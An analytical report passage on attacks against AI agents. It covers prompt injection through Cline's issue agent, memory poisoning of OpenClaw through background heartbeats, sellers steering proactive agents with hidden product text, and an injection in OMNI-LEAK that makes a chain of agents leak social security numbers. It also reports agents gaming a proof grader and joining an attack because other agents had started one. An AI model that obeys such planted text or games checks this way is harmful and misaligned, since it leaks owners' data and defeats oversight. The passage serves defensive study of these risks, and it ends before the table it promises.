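The TanStack attack did not involve an AI agent. It began with a pull request whose code ran with too many privileges, a mistake that GitHub (2026) blames for several earlier attacks. Arguably, then, Cline had an ordinary insecure build system and the agent was one more way into it.

Khan supplies much of the evidence for this view and agrees that none of the components was new. *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (Khan, 2024) described cache poisoning long before Cline added its agent. *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* recounts how Khan used the same method in December 2025 against Angular, Google's web application framework. A test workflow pasted the name of a code branch into a command, so Khan could run code by choosing a suitable name. He altered the cache, and by the next day a scheduled job had sent him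 a token. Google fixed the problem and paid him $31,337.

These cases show that removing the agent would not have made Cline's release process safe. Anyone who found another way to run code on the main branch could have used the same cache and tokens. The cases also make the later steps in Khan's reconstruction more credible, since he had used a cache to steal a token on a real project.

The objection is less convincing for the first two links. A conventional issue-labelling script would have treated the title as text, and opening an issue would not have run anything. Khan argues that attackers previously had to contribute code, compromise a maintainer or find a faulty workflow to get this far, whereas with Cline's agent they needed only a GitHub account and a persuasive issue title.

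The two flaws also need different repairs. Angular's developers could have passed the branch name to the command as a plain value, as a parameterised query does for a database. No equivalent exists for an issue title in a model's prompt, so Cline had to restrict who could start the agent or what it could do. Rizwan concludes that giving a model command access while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline's maintainers in effect granted that access while trying to answer bug reports faster, though few maintainers would do so knowingly.

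## Scheduled background work and poisoned memory

Cline's issue agent ran on a temporary machine, so an injection had to take effect before the job ended. OpenClaw, the agent that the altered Cline package installed, is a personal assistant that runs continuously, starts tasks on a schedule and keeps notes between sessions. An attacker can plant a false statement that such an agent reads today and that affects a decision it makes next week.

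### How a heartbeat works

OpenClaw's scheduled wake-up is called a heartbeat. According to the documentation page *Heartbeat*, OpenClaw sends the model a standing prompt every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. The model can then call tools, just as it would for the owner. If something needs attention, the agent messages the owner. If not, it gives a fixed reply that OpenClaw hides from the chat, so at the default rate an agent can wake 48 times on a quiet day without its owner seeing any of it.

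What the agent reads when it wakes depends on its setup. In July 2026, OpenClaw described its default prompt as deliberately broad so that the agent would review the inbox, calendar and reminders. The default is now narrower, and an owner who wants regular inbox checks creates a separate scheduled job.

The agent's short-term memory is the context of the current session, which carries over from one message to the next until a reset. Its long-term memory is a set of text files. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, a file of lasting facts called MEMORY.md loads at the start of each session, along with recent daily notes, and the agent can search older notes. The agent writes to these files when the owner asks, when it judges something worth recording, and automatically before OpenClaw condenses a long conversation. A background process called dreaming later moves selected items from the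 daily notes into MEMORY.md. In June, OpenClaw's *Dreaming* described this process as off by default, but it is now on by default.

### False information instead of a command

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that seems to come from a colleague and recommends a particular version of some software. The agent reads the email in the background and remembers the recommendation. Several days later the owner, who never saw the email, asks the agent to deploy the software, and the agent picks that version.

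This email looks like any honest recommendation. A filter that looks for commands might have caught an indirect prompt injection, such as an order to install something, but this email gives no order. Rules that limit what a stranger's text may cause the agent to do also help less here, because the owner requested the deployment herself.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested how well a filter blocks plain false statements. The test used Aegis, an agent memory program made by Karunanidhi's company, and a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a model invented a wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges that asserted it. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists and the planted exchange said 15. The filter had caught 83% of the indirect injections in a standard collection, but it blocked none of the 360 false memories. These made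 up about 1.2% of the stored material and reduced the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%.

The attacker in this test knew the questions in advance, which is more realistic for a customer-service agent than for someone's personal assistant. On the other hand, the attacker did not try to refine the wording. Karunanidhi argues that a better filter of the same kind would not help, because the false fact is the only thing wrong with the text. To detect that 15 was false, the filter would already need the correct number of playlists.

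### The OpenClaw study

In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether such information could pass from an agent's background reading to the advice it gives its owner. They divide the route into exposure, memory and behaviour. Exposure happens when a heartbeat brings the agent into contact with a false claim. In the memory stage, the claim stays in the session's context, and the agent may also save it to a file. Behaviour is what the agent later does for its owner.

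The first step leads easily to the second because OpenClaw runs heartbeats in the same session as the owner's conversation. The model receives a heartbeat prompt much as it receives a message from the owner. A forum post that the agent reads at three in the morning can still be in its context when the owner asks a question at nine.

To expose the test agents to false posts, the researchers built MissClaw, a private copy of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. The copy kept the false posts away from real agents and let the researchers control everything the test agents saw. The attacker could run several accounts and might be a moderator, but had no access to the agent or its files.

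The nine test cases covered three areas:

- **Software security:** a post recommended a version of a real package that had a known security flaw.
- **Financial decisions:** a post favoured one of two invented cryptocurrency services, the one with an undisclosed weakness.
- **Academic references:** a discussion cited a paper that does not exist.

The agent later got an ordinary question, such as which version to install or which papers to read. The five agents tested all ran Claude Haiku 4.5 but had different personalities written into their settings. A model judged whether each answer followed the false claim, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

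#### In the same session

In the first experiment, the agent read the post during a heartbeat and received the related request straight afterwards. The researchers varied whether a moderator had written the post and whether all the comments agreed with it. The false claim had the most influence when both conditions held, and agreement mattered more than the moderator's status. A single doubting comment was enough to break the agreement. This helps attackers, who may not be able to become moderators but can open several accounts that agree with each other.

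The figure of up to 61% comes from these most favourable conditions and from the most easily misled agent, which was configured to be bold and dismiss warnings. The agent with a sceptical personality followed the false claim 17% of the time, and the average for all five agents was 47%. Access to web search during the request lowered the average only to 44%. The agents could choose whether to search, and some that did still trusted the post.

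Haiku 4.5 had resisted injected commands fairly well in the Gray Swan competition. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but they suggest that a model can be good at ignoring commands from untrusted sources and still accept claims from such sources as true.

#### In a later session

The second experiment kept the moderator and the unanimous comments. After the heartbeat, the researchers gave the agent some unrelated tasks, asked it to save its memory in one of several ways, and ended the session. They then made the related request in a new session, without mentioning the forum. A third experiment repeated this with the false post hidden among 19 ordinary ones in a growing feed, while OpenClaw trimmed old tool output as it normally does.

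| What the user asked the agent to save | One post: saved | One post: misled later | One in 20: saved | One in 20: misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anything interesting from today | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| What it had learned today | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Useful findings from the whole session, in MEMORY.md | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

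The headline figures, 91% saved and 76% misled, come from the last and most explicit request. Many users would say something closer to "save everything important", which gave 64% and 42%. The table's "misled later" columns also come from runs without web search. With search, the 75.6% fell to 42.2% and the 17.8% to 11.1%. Search helped more here than in the first experiment, perhaps because the forum discussion was no longer in the agent's context.

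The row of zeros serves as a control. Agents that saved nothing never gave the misleading answer in a new session, so the wrong answers in the other rows must have come from the saved notes. The zeros are weaker evidence of safety, because an agent that runs long enough may save notes without being asked.

Mixing the false post with other posts greatly weakened the attack. The mixed-feed results better represent an agent browsing a forum, while the single-post results are closer to an agent being directed to a particular discussion. Financial claims were the most effective in the mixed feed. With the most explicit request, agents saved them in 60% of runs and acted on them in 33%. The percentages are consistent with 45 runs per condition, one for each combination of agent and case, so small differences, such as the lower save rate for "everything important" in the mixed feed, could easily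 be due to chance.

The experiments used one model family and posts that did not change in response to the agent. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker who tailored the claims to a particular agent might do better. Newer models might also be harder to mislead than Haiku 4.5, but the study doesn't show by how much.

### What has changed since the study

Zhang and colleagues tested the version of OpenClaw released on 24 January 2026, and their percentages apply only to that version. A fix proposed on 16 February would remove from the session's transcript any heartbeat that ended with nothing to report, but they did not test it. They think the fix deals with only one symptom, because the agent still processes what it reads in the background in the same memory context as the owner's conversation. They add that owners may never look at the transcript, even when it contains the heartbeats.

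By default, OpenClaw heartbeats still run in the shared session. The owner can turn on a setting that gives each heartbeat a fresh session, but the documentation presents it mainly as a way to save money. Separating background reading from the owner's conversation would block the short-term route, but it would not block a false note that the agent writes to a shared file.

OpenClaw has done more to protect long-term memory. It now labels each entry in its memory index as coming from the owner, from the agent's work on the owner's material, or from an untrusted source. It stores these labels where the model can't rewrite them. Files marked untrusted no longer load automatically, and the dreaming process leaves untrusted items out of MEMORY.md.

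These protections depend on correct labels. In July, OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* acknowledged that the program did not track where content came from within a turn. If the owner asked a question and the agent answered from a web page, the answer got the owner's level of trust. A false claim on that page could then enter memory as trusted information, so the labels would not have prevented the attack in this case.

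### How the source gets lost

When a user asks an agent to search for something, the answer often comes with a link. If she asks which version of a login package to install, and the agent recommends one and cites a forum post, she can open the post, see that nobody she knows wrote it, and look for an official security notice instead.

If the agent read the same post during a heartbeat, its owner may get the same recommendation without the link. The agent has summarised the post in its notes, perhaps as "version 3.2.1 is stable in production", and its answer days later looks like existing knowledge. Zhang and colleagues call this source laundering and argue that it makes the owner more likely to trust the claim. That is plausible, but they tested only agents, so they didn't measure how much a visible source affects owners' trust. A link also protects only people who open it, and a search the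 owner requested can still lead to a fake site, as in the DeBank case.

Information can lose its source without anyone intending harm. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes how this happens when an agent rewrites a web page in its own words. The resulting note looks like the agent's own harmless memory, and a program that inspects it finds nothing suspicious.

### Agents steered by a service provider

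What an agent reads in the background can also affect decisions its owner makes personally. A proactive agent makes suggestions without being asked, such as a product for an upcoming trip. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied in October whether a company could get such an agent to promote its product by writing only the text attached to it.

Unlike the false posts in the OpenClaw study, this attack was an injection, and the facts about the product were true. The hidden instructions told the agent to focus on the product, connect it to what the agent knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The company knew nothing about the user and never received private information. It relied on the agent to read the user's notes and find the most persuasive reasons.

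The researchers created 144 test situations from 24 kinds of task, with two user profiles and three levels of product quality for each. Every situation offered three products, and the promoted one always met the user's basic requirements. GPT-5 played the assistant in three existing test environments for proactive agents, and six different models played the users. The table shows how often the simulated users chose the promoted product, averaged over the six models.

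| Environment | Neutral product text | Injected product text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 points |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 points |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 points |

The injection worked in all 18 combinations of environment and user model. Personal reasons mattered most. In PARE, with GPT-5 also playing the user, instructions to focus on the product raised the product's share from 11.8% to 43.8%, and adding an instruction to use the user's private context raised it to 79.9%. Adding offers of help instead gave only 34.0%. When Wang and colleagues replayed 43 of the proposals, doubling a proposal's length hardly improved acceptance, and simulated users rejected every proposal that described the wrong configuration.

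Better service may explain some of this increase, but it can't explain all of it. With neutral text, the PARE agent almost never explained how the product matched the user's needs, so the injection also made it more thorough. The increase was smallest in ProPerSim, where the agent already received the user's history automatically. But the promoted product was the weaker choice in a third of the situations. Even if the PARE users chose it every time in the other two thirds, they must have chosen it in at least 61% of the cases where it was weaker to reach the overall rate of 86.9%.

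The researchers also ran 25 longer conversations in which the user could object or suggest alternatives. The company's goal was, for example, to get the user to attend an event or take on unpaid work. Full agreement rose from two conversations (8%) to six (24%). The agent gave some support to the company's goal in 92% of conversations, up from 32%.

All the users were simulated, and a language model may respond to a well-matched argument differently from a real buyer. The study still identifies a weakness in relying on the owner's final approval. The owner sees an accurate description of a suitable product and of her own needs, but she can't see from the proposal that the seller influenced the choice.

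### Defending a memory

Early memory attacks required more of the attacker than a false forum post does. AgentPoison (2024) planted examples that an optimised trigger phrase would later retrieve. MINJA (2025) used ordinary queries to get an agent to store malicious reasoning, so the attacker needed no direct access to the memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes a later attack, Zombie Agents, which used web pages to get an agent to save instructions that changed its behaviour when it retrieved them.

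Defences against these attacks have improved but still leave large gaps. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning. In the benchmark *MemPoison* (2026), poisoned memories pushed ten undefended agents towards the attacker's answer in 55% to 67% of cases. Cleaning the stored memories reduced the overall rate to about 27%, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks. With cleaning, the rate ranged from 8% at the first of three difficulty levels to 37% at the third.

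Another approach is to prefer memories from trusted sources. Karunanidhi's program ranks memories by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question and the trustworthiness of their source, along with some smaller terms. Similarity had a weight of 0.60 and trust a weight of 0.15. The owner's own conversations scored 0.7 for trust and outside material scored 0. If the other terms are equal, an outside memory ranks higher only when its similarity advantage is greater than

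0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175.

The planted memories copied the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32. The default setting therefore had no measurable effect on accuracy, which was 31.7% with it and 30.0% without it. Changing the weights to 0.45 for similarity and 0.35 for trust raised the threshold to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%.

The stronger setting fails badly when the correct information comes from outside sources. In a test with no attack, Karunanidhi marked the memories that held the correct answers as untrusted. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2% because the program never retrieved them. This would be a serious problem in practice for an agent that handles email, which gets many of its most useful facts from other people. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved memories that may come from untrusted sources, but has not built or tested this. The results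 are more believable because Karunanidhi makes the product and had reason to want better ones.

Other proposals restrict what a memory can do. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) keeps untrusted notes separate from trusted memory and lets them in only as short, structured entries, which limits what the memory can express. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) ties a note's authority to its original source, which a separate monitor records, so the agent can't make a web page trustworthy by summarising it. This could stop a stranger's note from authorising a payment, but it can't establish whether the note is true, so a false note may still influence the agent's advice.

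### People absorb false claims too

This weakness may not be specific to agents. A developer who saw a moderator and four other users vouch for a software version might install it too. Zhang and colleagues compare the agents to people, citing psychological research in which people remembered things they had been told as things they had seen, forgot where a claim came from, or went along with a visible majority. Their study had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show that agents are more easily misled than people. The sceptical agent was misled 17% of the time in the first experiment, and many people might have done worse.

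But a mistake is harder to correct when an agent does the reading. A developer who read the forum herself might remember the discussion when she later hears about a security flaw. If her agent read it, she has nothing to remember, and she may assume the agent checked the claim before recommending the software.

Agents could also keep track of sources better than people, who can't help forgetting where they read something. A program can save the source with every note and show it whenever the agent uses the note. Human gullibility therefore doesn't excuse developers who let the source get lost, though it may excuse an agent for believing a convincing post.

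## What running many agents in parallel adds

A convincing forum post can mislead every agent that reads it, and a swarm may have dozens of agents reading the same forum. Even if those agents never exchange messages, they give an attacker more chances than one agent would, because together they read more text. They also tend to run on the same model and use the same accounts, so a successful attack can do more damage.

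### The chance of at least one hijacking

An encounter occurs when an agent reads text that an attacker has planted. The formula for repeated attempts applies here too. If each of *n* encounters has an independent chance *p* of leading to a hijacking, the chance of at least one hijacking is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.5%, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan competition, and *n* = 200, that chance is 63%. The expected number of hijackings, *np*, is one.

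A reviewer who stops 90% of the harmful actions lowers the effective rate to 0.05%. The table separates the effect of more encounters from the effect of losing the reviewer.

| Encounters | Reviewer stops 90% | No reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 63% |

The risk in the formula depends only on the number of encounters, so one agent that read 200 planted texts would face the same 63% risk as 200 agents that read one each. A swarm is more exposed only because it reads faster. Nakibly and Babo found about one hidden attack in every 3.3 million GitHub items. An agent reading 1,000 items a day would meet one about every nine years, while 200 agents reading different items would meet one about every 16 days. At *p* = 0.5%, one of the 200 agents would be hijacked about once every nine years. An attacker who targets a particular owner could make encounters much more frequent.

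The least certain number here is *p*. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models on four benchmarks and found no sign that the benchmarks ranked the models alike (agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1). Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks covered different risks, but tests of indirect injection alone can also disagree. On a Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic ran, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. OpenAI's own tests ranked the three in the opposite order, with average attack success rates of 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94%, according to TechRepublic, which warns that these are not probabilities of a breach in real use. The 63% figure therefore illustrates how exposure grows and doesn't estimate the risk to any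 real swarm.

### When copies fail together

Now suppose that all 200 agents run the same model and read the same planted page, and that a given attack text works on either all of them or none. If 0.5% of such texts work, a randomly chosen one has a 0.5% chance of hijacking all 200 agents and otherwise hijacks none. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which 1% of texts work, each on half the agents.

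| How the 200 agents fail | Chance of any hijacking | Average number hijacked when it happens | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | 1.6 | 1 |
| Half of them, for one text in 100 | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| All or none | 0.5% | 200 | 1 |

The expected number of lost agents is the same in every row, but the chance of losing ten or more is less than one in ten million in the first row and 0.5% in the last.

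An attack that works on one copy of a model seems more likely, but not certain, to work on another. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, summarises a US government test in which repeating the same attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attack had worked on either every copy or none, repetition would have added nothing. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, two attempts would already have reached 82%. Models choose their words partly at random, and each agent has a different task in its context, so a page that hijacks one copy may not hijack another.

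Agents that do the same job share its weak points. In Anthropic's coding tests of Claude Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios and succeeded in 0.56% of them. If every attempt had been equally likely to work, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 27 scenarios, but it did so in only 13. In the computer-use tests, all the successes came from one scenario out of 14, where roughly one attempt in 13 worked. An owner whose 200 agents all do a job like that one faces a much higher risk than the 0.54% average across all 14 scenarios.

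### An attacker who tests first

The 0.5% chance in the all-or-none case applies to an attacker who plants a text without knowing whether it works. Someone with access to the same model can test texts on their own copy first. At that rate, finding one that works takes 200 tries on average, and the failures happen on the attacker's account, where the owner of the agents can't see them. The attacker then plants only the successful text, and it works on all 200 of the owner's agents.

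If the attacker tests texts beforehand, the expected number of hijackings changes from *np* to *nq*, where *q* is the chance that a text that worked in the test works again on the owner's agents. In the all-or-none case, *q* is 1. In practice it is lower, but it can be far higher than *p*. The US standards agency NIST reports that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose sharply once government testers developed new attacks specifically for it. An attacker may not need to test on the same model the owner uses, since attacks that beat the most resistant model in the Gray Swan competition often worked on others.

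Anthropic objects that real attackers usually don't know how the target agent is set up, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. These objections apply well to a private agent with unusual tools and instructions. They are weaker for a coding agent that anyone can install with the same default settings, because an attacker can practise on an almost identical copy without alerting the target's owner. The model's provider might still notice the attempts.

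### Would a mixture of models help?

An owner could divide the 200 agents equally among four models. If the models' weaknesses were unrelated, a random attack text would have about a 2% chance of working on one of them, and would then hijack only 50 agents. Losses would be smaller but more frequent, and the expected number of hijacked agents would still be one. The owner would also be better protected against an attacker who had tested on only one of the four models.

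Different models can have the same weaknesses, however. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measured this by estimating the fewest distinct attacks needed to break every model in a group. For each harmful request, a program searched for an attack that broke as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeated the search on the rest. A group of six models, five from the Qwen family and one Llama, initially required 3.26 attacks on average. The average fell to 3.07 after the researchers trained all six on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and to 1.73 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. In a more varied group of eight models from five companies, it fell from 5.41 to 3.82.

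The number could fall because each model became easier to break, even if the models' weaknesses remained different. In a third group, of ten small models, the measure for breaking 85% of the group fell by 15.0% during training, while the models' individual robustness fell by only 5.3%. This suggests that their weaknesses became more alike. But the attacks were jailbreaks by an attacker with full access to the models, so the result is only indirect evidence about agents that read planted text.

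Studies of ordinary mistakes also suggest that using models from several companies gives less protection than an owner might expect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of agents in financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies failed together more than two weak models from the same company did. The study leaves open whether this holds in other fields.

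An owner might instead ask several agents to do the same task and accept the majority's answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment with twelve models and 224 programming problems, in which a vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. An attacker who can influence most of the voters with one page would damage the vote more than ordinary errors do, because the agreement would make the attacker's answer look well supported.

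*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes copies of one base model as the normal arrangement in multi-agent systems, since varying the agents takes resources and gives up the convenience of a standard system.

### What one hijacked agent can reach

Whether it is better for agents to fail separately or together depends on what they share. Suppose each agent has access to private data worth *a*, and all of them have access to a common store worth *S*, which an attacker can take through any one agent. The expected loss is

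*npa* + *S* × (chance of at least one hijacking).

With *n* = 200 and *p* = 0.5%, this is *a* + 0.63*S* if the agents fail independently and *a* + 0.005*S* if they either all fail together or don't fail at all. Independent failures are therefore about 127 times worse for the common store. Mixing models also makes the common store less safe against a random attack text, because a weakness in any one of the four models is enough to compromise it. Simultaneous failure is worse when the attacker needs many agents at once, for example to win a vote or flood a website with traffic.

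The most valuable thing agents share is often a credential. If 200 agents use the same access token, an attacker who gets it from one of them can do whatever the token permits, including work that the hijacked agent was never assigned. The owner then has to cancel the token, which stops the other 199 agents too. Separate tokens would let the owner cut off one agent without stopping the rest, and see in the logs which agent had acted.

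Attacks can also spread more slowly through shared files, even if the agents never send each other messages. A hijacked agent with permission to edit a project's standing instructions can change what every later agent on the project reads at the start. Shared caches and package stores work similarly, as at Cline, except that the later job runs the attacker's code, so the attack doesn't depend on a model following malicious instructions.

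*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds this two-step pattern into a security test. It treats a poisoned skill or memory both as a result an attacker can achieve through one agent and as the starting point for further harm. Across twelve models and three agent programs, agents often failed to recognise attacks, particularly those involving compromised skills or saved state. The owner's other agents may have more trouble recognising an altered skill because they find it where the owner keeps approved ones.

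### Attacks on the budget

Agents may also share a spending limit, which an attacker can use up by making them do needless work. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered the text of otherwise ordinary MCP servers so that an agent had to call the same tool many times, with a long output for each call. The server supplied the real result only at the end. The agent still completed its task, so an owner who checked only the answer would have found nothing wrong.

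Across six models, the attack multiplied the output per request by 66 to 658. The largest increase was with Mistral Large, which wrote an average of 57,255 tokens instead of 87. The increase was so large partly because the honest task needed very little output. With Llama 3.3 70B, on one of the two sets of tasks, the attack worked and the agent still answered correctly in 96.2% of cases. With honest servers, it answered correctly in 98.1%. The extra work also filled 35% to 74% of the GPU memory that holds the models' working context, so other agents on the same hardware could slow down even if they never used the malicious tool. Zhou and colleagues ran these tests in a simulator, not on commercial agents.

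A long tool result keeps costing money while it stays in the context, because the owner pays for the model to process it again at every later step. If the starting prompt has *P* tokens and each call adds *T*, the total input over *N* calls is

*NP* + *TN*(*N* − 1)/2.

If *P* and *T* are both 1,000 tokens, ten calls process 55,000 tokens and twenty process 210,000, so doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples the input.

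*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports prices for 69 attack sessions. Of these, 51 cost more than $0.10, and the most expensive cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive ordinary session. One session processed 14,293 times as much input as its first step, but the dollar figures are more informative because the sessions began with requests of only 2 to 10 tokens.

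These amounts are small for one agent. But if 200 agents each ran one session an hour for eight hours and always used the malicious tool, the sessions would cost about $1,300 at the study's average of $0.82 per attack session, compared with about $22 for ordinary sessions. The increase may be smaller in practice. Zhang and colleagues cite *Clawdrain*, which tested a malicious skill in a realistic OpenClaw setup and found that token use rose only six- or sevenfold.

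A shared spending limit prevents a huge bill, but an attack on one agent can use up the allowance and stop all the others. A limit for each agent contains the damage better, though it can still interrupt legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues found that only 13 of 24 long tasks succeeded under a fixed limit of $0.10, compared with 22 under a policy that released more money when the program could verify progress.

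### Less review for each agent

An owner who divides an hour a day evenly among agents can spend six minutes checking each of ten agents, but only 18 seconds checking each of 200. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a hidden defect. At that pace, a person who did nothing else for eight hours could check the work of about 44 agents that produced one result each, and any other agents would go unchecked.

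Suppose 200 agents each have one encounter a day and the reviewer reads 44 of the results, chosen at random. Even if she stops every hijacking in the work she reads, the chance that at least one gets past her is still 54%, compared with 63% if she reads nothing. The real chance may be higher, because an agent may have sent data away before she sees its result. Although the number of agents and the share of their work that is reviewed are separate in the formula, a larger swarm usually lowers that share.

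Sending only suspicious cases to a person helps, but the number of such cases also grows with the swarm. At one blocked action in 47,000, the billion monitoring decisions at Anthropic in August imply about 21,000 blocks that month. Reviewing each for one minute would take about 350 hours, or about a month's work for two people. A classifier can more easily handle the extra work as the owner adds agents. But if all the agents rely on the same classifier, an action it wrongly allows for one may be allowed for all.

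### Are many narrow agents safer than one powerful agent?

Defenders of swarms can reply that dividing work among many agents lets operators give each one very little access. An agent that can only read calendars can't send money, even if an attacker completely controls it. This is the principle of least privilege, which can't restrict a single agent nearly as much if that agent has to handle email, files and payments.

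The argument works well under favourable conditions. Suppose one agent controls ten equally valuable accounts and has 200 encounters at *p* = 0.5%. It has a 63% chance of being hijacked and losing all ten, for an average loss of 6.3 accounts. Now give each account to a separate agent and divide the encounters equally, so that each agent has 20. Each agent then has a 9.5% chance of being hijacked. The chance of losing at least one account is still 63%, but the average loss drops to about one account.

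This advantage depends on the agents being actually separate. If they all use one credential that opens every account, the owner loses all ten accounts when any agent is hijacked, and the average loss returns to 6.3. A shared store that the agents trust can have the same effect. Dividing the reading among the agents matters just as much. If each of the ten agents reads all 200 planted texts, each has a 63% chance of being hijacked, so the average loss is again 6.3 accounts, and it is almost certain that at least one agent will be hijacked.

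A tested attack text can also remove much of the benefit of narrow access if it reaches all ten agents and works on each of them. The attacker would still need an instruction that does harm with each agent's particular tools, which is harder than directing one agent that has every tool. Narrow access therefore still helps, but less than it would if the agents failed independently, as the calculation assumes.

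Restricting an agent may also make it less likely to be hijacked, but the evidence is weak. VentureBeat compared results for Claude Opus 4.6 in two settings that differed in both the kind of interface and the agent's freedom, so the comparison doesn't show that removing an agent's tools makes its model more resistant.

An agent with a narrow job doesn't always have narrow access, as the case of Cline's issue agent showed. A few jobs also require an agent to read text from strangers and hold valuable powers, so those agents remain dangerous even with well-chosen permissions. An agent that pays invoices, for example, has to read documents from outside the company and be able to send money. Giving calendar and email archive access to other agents doesn't protect the payments.

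## Attacks that arrive through other agents

Agents that divide up work have to send each other messages, and an attacker can use those messages too. For example, one agent could read outside email and pass only the amount and the account number to the agent that pays invoices, so that the paying agent never reads a stranger's text. But an attacker who hijacks the reading agent could still choose the account number.

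A hijacked teammate is a hijacked agent in the owner's own swarm. The other agents expect messages from it and usually act on them. A hostile outside agent belongs to someone else and has no permissions on the owner's systems, so it can only ask, offer or persuade, for example by answering a question on a forum. A self-replicating injection is an injected instruction that makes a hijacked agent copy the instruction to places where other agents will read it, so the attacker has to place it only once.

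An owner can block outside agents completely, though this means losing some useful information. Blocking messages between teammates would defeat the purpose of having them work together.

### How a message gains authority on the way

Suppose a stranger poses as one of a company's suppliers and emails to say that the supplier's bank details have changed. The agent that reads the mail tells the orchestrator that the supplier has a new account and the next payment should go there. The orchestrator asked for this report and received it from an agent the owner set up, so the report has that agent's authority, which the email lacked. Nothing in the report shows that its only source was an email from an unknown address.

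Notes in an agent's memory can lose their source in the same way over several days. When agents pass messages to each other, this can happen in seconds and recur at every handover. If the orchestrator passes the instruction on, the agent that makes payments receives it as an order from the agent in charge.

The orchestrator can't ignore what its teammates write, because it has to change its plan when one of them reports a missing file or a failed test. An attacker's instruction can arrive in the same kind of report.

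Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that training models as subagents, which carry out parts of a task for an orchestrator, could leave them broadly open to influence from peers and orchestrators. A misbehaving agent might then get help by asking for it. Redwood is concerned with agents that misbehave without an attacker, but a hijacked agent could ask for help in the same way.

According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools for messaging each other and encourages them to achieve goals together. The article raises the question of whether such models could be tricked into working against their users when they meet outside agents on the internet.

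The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence that agents influence one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that OpenAI's agents reasoned that they should continue the attack because others had already begun it. The foundation adds that it is unclear how strong this effect is. An agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the messages may only have helped it justify what it was doing anyway.

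Agents can also resist each other. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematical conjectures. Within an hour, some found a way to fool the program that graded their proofs, and the trick spread through a shared library and direct messages. Other agents used the same channels to audit the false proofs, warn their peers and file complaints. The experiment had no attacker, but it suggests that one bad message won't necessarily persuade every agent in a swarm, and that cutting the agents off from each other would also have blocked the warnings.

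### OMNI-LEAK: one injection, three agents

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single injection could pass through an orchestrator and steal data. They built a system like those companies use to answer questions about their records. A user talks to an orchestrator, which can call one agent to query a database and another to send emails. The database had a public table of employees and a private table that included their social security numbers.

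Only privileged users could access the private table. For other users, the database agent could neither read the table nor tell that it existed, so an attacker without privileges could not get the numbers by asking for them, however persuasively.

Instead, the attacker plants text in a field of the public table. A junior employee might be able to do this directly, or a customer might do it through a complaint that the company's software files automatically. Later, a privileged user asks an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in. The database agent reads the planted text, uses the privileged user's access to retrieve the social security numbers, and returns them with a request to email them to the attacker's address. The orchestrator passes this request to the email agent, which sends the numbers.

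Access control does not fail in this attack, because the database agent is working for someone authorized to see the data. This is the confused deputy problem spread across three agents. Only one of them reads the attacker's words, and the agent that sends the data out receives an ordinary instruction from its orchestrator.

Naik and colleagues wrote ten attack texts, each in two versions, one for an attacker who knew the private table's layout and one for an attacker who didn't. They combined these with five ordinary questions and three database sizes and repeated each combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. An attack counted as a success only if the right numbers reached the right address. The table shows the average number of questions per leak, with ranges covering the three database sizes.

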